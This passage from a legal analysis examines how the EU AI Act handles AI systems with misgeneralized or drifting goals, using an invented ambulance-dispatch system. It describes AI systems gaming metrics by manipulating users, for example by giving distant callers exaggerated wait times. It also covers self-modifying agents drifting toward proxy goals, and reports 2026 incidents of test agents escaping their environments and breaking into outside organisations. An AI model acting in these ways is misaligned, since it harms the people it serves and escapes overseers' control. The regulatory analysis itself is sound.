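AESIA's example of a police system that separates true crime reports from false ones could also create a feedback loop. Officers can correct the system's errors, and the provider can use these corrections in later training. But if the system labels a true report as false and nobody investigates it, the officers may never discover the error. The corrections would then come mostly from reports that the system had labelled as true.

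### Learning to change the surroundings

In the dispatch example, the callers' disappearance was a side effect of the system's choices. A learning system might also learn to change its surroundings because doing so improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

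The paper's main example is a content recommendation algorithm. Its developers want it to improve its results by learning what its users like, but it can also improve its results by altering their tastes or driving away the people who are hardest to please. The incentive to do either is "hidden" if it exists but training doesn't lead the algorithm to act on it.

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated recommender whose choices affect which users it serves later, and simple tests for whether a learner exploits this influence. They found that changes to the learning algorithm can cause a learner to act on a previously hidden incentive. One such change is adding meta-learning, an outer layer of training that adjusts how the system learns. A provider could therefore test a learning system, find no attempt to influence its users, and then introduce the problem with what looks like a routine improvement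 to training.

If the invented provider rewarded its system for short average response times, the system would score better whenever distant patients stopped calling. If the system also told callers how long they would have to wait, it could learn that distant callers often hang up when they hear a long estimate, and start giving them long estimates more often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises similar concerns about agents that modify themselves. It describes agents that write new skills for themselves, test them and store those that pass. If an agent's tests are flawed, it may store a bad skill and build later skills on it. The guide also warns that an agent that rewrites its own instructions or retrains its own weights may drift towards a proxy for its original goal.

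These are warnings rather than experimental results, but there is some evidence that drift can be measured. Nannini and colleagues cite Rath's study of systems with several language-model agents, whose performance declined unevenly, in ways that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect.

### What the subparagraph leaves out

The subparagraph clearly covers the thinned-out log if the provider keeps retraining the dispatch system. The system's choices are biased towards nearby patients, and they influence the data it learns from next. The duty applies even if the provider doesn't know that the system has a wrong goal.

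But a system can learn the same goal without a feedback loop. Suppose the provider retrains it after a summer of festivals in the city centre, when most urgent calls came from nearby. Even though the log is complete and correct, the system learns to prefer the nearest call, and in the autumn it neglects the suburb. No output has influenced any input, so the subparagraph doesn't apply.

Steering people is a borderline case. If the system exaggerates the waiting time to discourage distant callers, its estimates are biased and change its later input. If it gives distant callers truthful estimates and nearby callers none, each output is accurate, so an authority would have to argue that the selection is biased. That argument is plausible but less certain.

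Gardhouse and colleagues see this narrowness as a serious weakness. They write that, for systems that change their behaviour after deployment, the Act focuses "almost exclusively" on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. They consider this concern important but say it "captures only a subset of the potential failures of agentic systems" and leaves out changes in an agent's objectives.

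They are right about the subparagraph, but it isn't the only rule that applies. Nolte and colleagues point out that frozen models can also change their surroundings, and may then become less accurate because nobody updates them. Although the subparagraph doesn't mention these models, they argue that providers may still have to address such loops to meet the accuracy requirement in Article 15(1).

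The same argument should apply to a learning system whose goal drifts without a feedback loop. The special rule for learning systems adds a duty, and nothing in it suggests that they are exempt from the general duty. That would be the reply to a provider who objected that the legislators deliberately limited the special rule to biased outputs.

However, the accuracy requirement is only as reliable as the data used to check it. Measured against the thinned-out log, the dispatch system's accuracy rises while its service stays just as bad. An authority would need figures that the system's choices haven't affected in this way, such as hospital records of seriously ill patients who arrived by car.

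### When learning makes a system legally new

The AI Act is built around an assessment that the provider carries out at a particular time, before the system reaches the market. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) goes further and states that the Act assumes static models and fixed decision logic, which is too strong because the Act has rules for systems that keep learning.

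Under Article 3(23), a later change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose (Ferrario, 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*). Under recital 128, the modified system is a new system that needs a new conformity assessment.

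Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. As *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI agents for credit decisions, summarises it, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

Suppose the dispatch system ranked calls by urgency when its provider assessed it, but later learned to put the nearest call first. This doesn't change its intended purpose, which depends on what the provider has written and said about the system. The change is therefore substantial only if it affects compliance. An authority could rely on the accuracy requirement, since a system that has gone from choosing the right patient in 94% of decisions to 60% has almost certainly become less compliant.

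A provider that planned for its system to learn has a weak case for saying that it therefore planned for whatever the system learned. The exception in Article 43(4) covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", and a plan to retrain every three months does not predetermine a fall in accuracy to 60%. Even if the exception applied, it would only spare the provider a new assessment, and the system would still have to comply with Article 15.

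A more careful provider could limit what the system can learn. The credit agents in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* can change only certain settings in the software around the model, and each change must pass a gate before it takes effect. The dispatch provider could similarly let its system update its estimates of driving times but keep the weight it gives to distance fixed. The documentation could then describe every permitted change in advance.

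To illustrate the difficulty, Ferrario uses the example of an AI system that sorts patients in a hospital emergency department into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it on new hospital data for about a month and adds fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and some stop trusting it.

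In Ferrario's philosophical framework, a system remains the same only if three things don't change: its function, the requirements that make it trustworthy, and the degree to which it meets them. By that standard, the hospital system has probably become a different one unless the provider planned the changes in advance. The Act is less strict and doesn't treat every such difference as a substantial modification. But the clinicians' suspicion is reasonable, because a system's goal can change while its accuracy stays stable if it exchanges one kind of mistake for another.

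Gradual change is the hardest to fit into these rules. Nannini and colleagues compare them with the test in the Commission's Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product law. Under that test, a software update makes a product new if three conditions hold:

- it changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate;
- the hazard has changed or the risk has increased;
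- someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

This works for an update made on a particular day. It fits poorly with an agent whose memory gradually changes its behaviour, because the change has no single date and nobody supplies the agent again. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the "deepest structural tension" in the current rules. They consider foreseen behaviour, such as choosing among documented tools, unproblematic, and treat unplanned updates to a model's weights as likely candidates for substantial modification. They place lasting memory that changes an agent's behaviour among the hardest cases.

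They recommend saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and setting thresholds that trigger a new assessment. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline. If the dispatch system's accuracy fell by two percentage points every three months, each version would perform much like the last, but after two years the system would be 16 points less accurate than the one the provider had assessed.

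Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace how the agent's behaviour drifts. That follows if the provider has no other way to show that the agent is still accurate and robust. But a provider that regularly tested the agent on fresh cases, with doctors judging urgency independently, might be able to show this without tracing every change in the agent's memory.

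For emergency dispatch, the provider also carries out any new conformity assessment itself. If it tested the changed system on the thinned-out log, the system could pass again with a score that overstated its performance.

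## Other duties in the Act that reach a wrong goal

If the Court of Justice decided that "errors, faults or inconsistencies" means only breakdowns, the provider of the hypothetical dispatch system would have a good defence under Article 15(4). It would still owe other duties under the Act, most of which don't depend on the disputed words. Some apply before the system is sold, some while it is in use, and some only after it has put people at risk.

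### Risk management before sale

Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The first step, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, is to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.

The basic duty in Article 9(1) applies whatever the technical cause of the risk. In the dispatch example, the risk is that a critically ill patient waits while a crew treats a minor injury. A system crash, a map with missing streets or a learned preference for the nearest call could each cause this. Schnitzer and colleagues classify the duty as an organisational one, with equivalents in general standards such as ISO 31000, rather than one aimed at risks specific to AI. Because the duty is so general, an authority doesn't have to find an "error"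 or a "fault" in such a case.

It does have to show that the risk was known or reasonably foreseeable. The outcome was clearly foreseeable, since choosing the wrong patient is one of the worst things a dispatch system can do. The provider might argue that it guarded against crashes and bad maps but couldn't have foreseen a learned preference for distance. That argument might have worked before 2022. Since Langosco, Shah and their colleagues published their experiments, anyone who trains a system on examples has had reason to ask which other goals would have scored just as well, and for emergency dispatch, distance is one of the first answers that come to mind.

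A provider would have a better excuse if its system had learned to rely on something obscure, such as the background noise on certain phones. The provider could have foreseen that the system might learn some wrong goal, but it could hardly have foreseen this particular one. The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must foresee a risk.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. A shortage of ambulances is therefore outside Article 9. Goal misgeneralization is covered even if nobody can promise to prevent it, because it is enough that the provider can mitigate the risk. One way to do so is a rule that blocks any order that puts a minor injury ahead of a suspected cardiac arrest. A warning that the system is untested in places where distant calls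 are often the most urgent would also help, but less.

The limit in Article 9(3) is more troubling for general-purpose agents, because the less anyone knows about controlling a risk, the easier it is to argue that Article 9 doesn't cover it. Article 9(5) requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, which should stop a provider from selling a system with a large risk that nobody can reduce. But read literally, paragraph 3 applies to all "risks referred to in this Article", including those in paragraph 5, so a risk that nobody can reduce wouldn't count. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would let providers ignore the dangers that are hardest to reduce. The reading also contradicts Teichmann's view that a provider shouldn't supply a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

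Gardhouse and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the Act tacitly assumes AI systems have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. They call these premises "brittle" for agents that act and adapt on their own. Article 9 is less vulnerable to this criticism than a one-off assessment would be, because its risk management process continues throughout the system's life. But the process starts from the system's intended purpose. That leads to a fairly short list of ways to harm people for a dispatch system, but the list for an office agent with access to email, files and payments would never be complete.

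The rules on testing in Article 9 are more specific. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Article 15(1) also requires systems to "perform consistently", but doesn't mention the intended purpose. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. If the dispatch provider required its system to put a distant cardiac arrest ahead of a nearby sprained ankle in at least 99% of trials, the invented system would fail, because it would do so in about 1%.

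Even with these duties in Article 9, the meaning of Article 15 affects what an authority has to prove. Under Article 9, the authority must show that the provider should have foreseen the risk, or tested or treated it inadequately. A provider that investigated carefully and still missed the wrong goal has probably complied. Under a broad reading of Article 15(4), the system itself must be as resilient as possible to the wrong rankings, and good documentation does not satisfy that duty.

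### Why competent behaviour is hard to notice

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable these people to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

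The words "unexpected performance" describe a wrong goal better than anything in Article 15(4), because people who bought a system to rank calls by urgency don't expect it to rank them by distance.

A wrong goal is harder to notice than a system crash, which everyone in the control room sees. An order to treat a sprained ankle first still arrives promptly, with the right address and the fastest route. It looks normal until the dispatcher compares it with a more urgent call lower on the list.

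Suppose that in each shift a dispatcher oversees 20 choices between two calls. Before the hypothetical suburb opens, about one of the 20 is wrong, and the dispatcher may put it down to a difficult judgement. After months of this, the dispatcher has good reason to trust the system. Once the suburb opens, about eight of the 20 are wrong. The dispatcher would soon notice if they still checked every choice, but might not if they had stopped.

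The provider could easily make the problem much more visible by showing the system's urgency estimates beside the ranking. The invented system estimates urgency correctly before it ranks the calls, so dispatchers would see a call marked "minor" above one marked "critical". This wouldn't work for a system that produces a ranking without separate estimates of urgency.

Article 14 only requires the provider to enable oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Buscemi and colleagues' proposed checks for this article include whether a human can take control at any time, whether operators can supervise the system, and whether tamper-evident logs record its decisions. The dispatch system could pass all of these checks without anyone finding out whether dispatchers would recognise a reason to intervene. A more informative test would be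 to insert rankings known to be wrong into a training exercise and count how many the dispatchers catch.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The overseer of an agent that takes hundreds of steps between checks has little chance to compare each choice with the alternatives. A stop button can still halt such an agent, but someone must first have a reason to press it.

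### Monitoring the system's performance

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. According to SpringLex's *Article 72*, these data can come from deployers or "other sources". "Performance" is a defined term in the Act, so a provider that monitors only response times and server failures hasn't done enough. The other sources matter too, because patients who gave up waiting would be missing from the ambulance service's log but might appear in hospital records.

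However, one purpose of the monitoring is to check that the system still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. If those requirements don't cover wrong goals, the provider has less to check the data against.

The older text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves the dispatch provider three months to use the guidance before Article 15 starts to apply.

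The date when monitoring and incident reporting become compulsory is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting, and Digital Policy Alert lists both duties as applicable from that date for AI in regulated products. But the Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to argue that any system is legally high-risk, so the dispatch provider probably has neither duty before December 2027.

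### Whether a wrong goal is a malfunction

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health or certain other kinds of damage. The word "malfunctioning" raises much the same question as "faults" in Article 15(4).

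The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction broadly, as any function "not performing as intended" or a failure to uphold the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. Its examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. The dispatch system's fall in accuracy from 94.1% to 59.8% clearly fits this description.

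An authority could cite the draft's definition of "malfunction" to support a broad reading of Article 15(4), or when a product component's classification depends on whether its "malfunctioning" endangers people. The provider could reply that a broad definition suits a reporting duty, which exists to give early warning, better than a rule on how to build systems. The draft is also non-binding and interprets a different word from those in Article 15(4). It is modest evidence, but it shows that the Commission doesn't think a system has to break down to malfunction.

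If the provider promises only short response times in its documents, a system that delivers them doesn't malfunction under this definition. It probably doesn't cause an "incident" either. The Act doesn't define that term, but the Commission describes it in the draft as an unplanned deviation in performance.

Causation may be a bigger obstacle to reporting. Under the draft, a malfunction causes a death if the death would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 15 out of 100 cardiac arrest patients survive if an ambulance comes immediately, but only 5 survive if it goes to someone with a sprained ankle first. Of 100 patients who have to wait, 95 die, and 85 of them would have died anyway, so the delays cause ten deaths. But the chance that the delay caused any particular death is only 10 in 95, or about 11%. If the provider judged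 each death separately by whether the delay probably caused it, it would report none of them.

This problem isn't limited to systems with wrong goals, but it is especially likely with them because they cause many similar delays rather than a single dramatic event. The Commission could address it in the final guidance by telling providers to report when a pattern across many cases shows that a system has caused deaths.

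A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Some of the best evidence of a wrong goal is in the model's weights and training data. Retraining the model at once, the obvious repair, could destroy that evidence. The draft mentions overwriting training data. The dispatch provider would need to preserve the old model and its data, and inform the authorities before changing the system.

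### When a system complies but is still dangerous

Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty depends on how courts read the other articles, because those determine whether there is a breach. Article 20 also requires a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

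The invented system might comply with the whole Act and still send ambulances to the wrong patients if the Court read Article 15 narrowly, the provider managed risk carefully, and the dispatchers had every tool they needed.

An authority could still act under Article 82. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the article covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. After evaluating the system and consulting the relevant national body for fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The authority's government informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides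 whether the measure was justified.

Article 79 takes its concept of risk from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which the danger must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose and foreseeable use. A dispatch system that chooses the wrong patient in two out of five decisions should meet that test. The authority doesn't have to identify an error, explain the model's goal or show that anyone broke a rule.

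Article 82 therefore matters most if Article 15 is narrow. It could also cover the case where the provider promised only short response times and the system delivered them, since the danger to patients doesn't depend on what the provider promised in its documents. Article 15(4) very probably doesn't reach that case on any reading.

But Article 82 is a weak replacement for a duty on providers. An authority must first discover the danger, probably after patients have died, and the provider has broken no rule by selling the system. A narrow reading of Article 15 would shift much of the work of finding wrong goals from providers to authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments currently have the technical expertise to supervise agents effectively.

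Article 82 also doesn't help with the hypothetical system that went live in autumn 2027 for private ambulance companies only. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, it doesn't apply to that system, because the system's design never changes significantly.

### Fines and compensation

A provider that breaches Article 9, 14 or 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. A dispatch company with an annual turnover of €20 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €600,000. If the AI Office supervises the provider, the Office can fine it for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the provider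 complies with an order.

Injured patients or bereaved families could seek compensation under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can reasonably expect an emergency dispatch system not to put a sprained ankle before a cardiac arrest, so the directive may cover a wrong goal even if Article 15 doesn't. Article 15 could also help claimants, because courts must presume a defect when they show that a product failed a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the harm they suffered. Linking a delayed response to a particular death could be as difficult as it is in incident reporting, although courts can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively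 difficult. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

All the duties so far, apart from product liability, apply only to high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

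The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, addresses wrong goals much more directly than Article 15 does. It names as a systemic risk loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source of systemic risk. Recital 110 already mentions the concern, but providers who sign the Code must assess it.

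These rules would do little for ambulance patients, because they cover large-scale dangers to the EU as a whole rather than a dispatch system's preference for nearby calls. If the dispatch provider had built its system on another company's model, that company would have to assess whether the model might escape human control, but not whether it would rank patients correctly. The dispatch provider could complain if it thought the model's developer had broken the rules. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a dedicated channel for companies that build on general-purpose models.

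### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google later reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using login details it had treated as part of the test. Google's case sounds at least partly like a mistake about where the test ended, which would be a capability failure.

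Whatever the agents' goals were, Article 15 would hardly have helped, even if it had already applied, because it covers only high-risk systems and testing an agent's hacking skills is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that pursues a goal nobody intended can therefore do serious damage without coming under Article 15.

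The rules for models with systemic risk fit better, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases the first test of the limits of the EU's rules, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal dispute it reported. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during a test as the company putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission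 compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording of the exemption favours Scannell, because the exemption depends on whether the model, rather than its effects, has reached the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system, so it probably does not cover an escape. The Commission's best textual argument is probably that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*. The reference to development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Scannell could answer that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, and that the provider must then look back at how it developed the model.

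The European Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. The experts warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered, among other things, whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings.

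Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and the maximum fine would be 3% of yearly sales. The case would probably depend on the research exemption and the duties for general-purpose models, so it is unlikely to settle what "errors, faults or inconsistencies" means.
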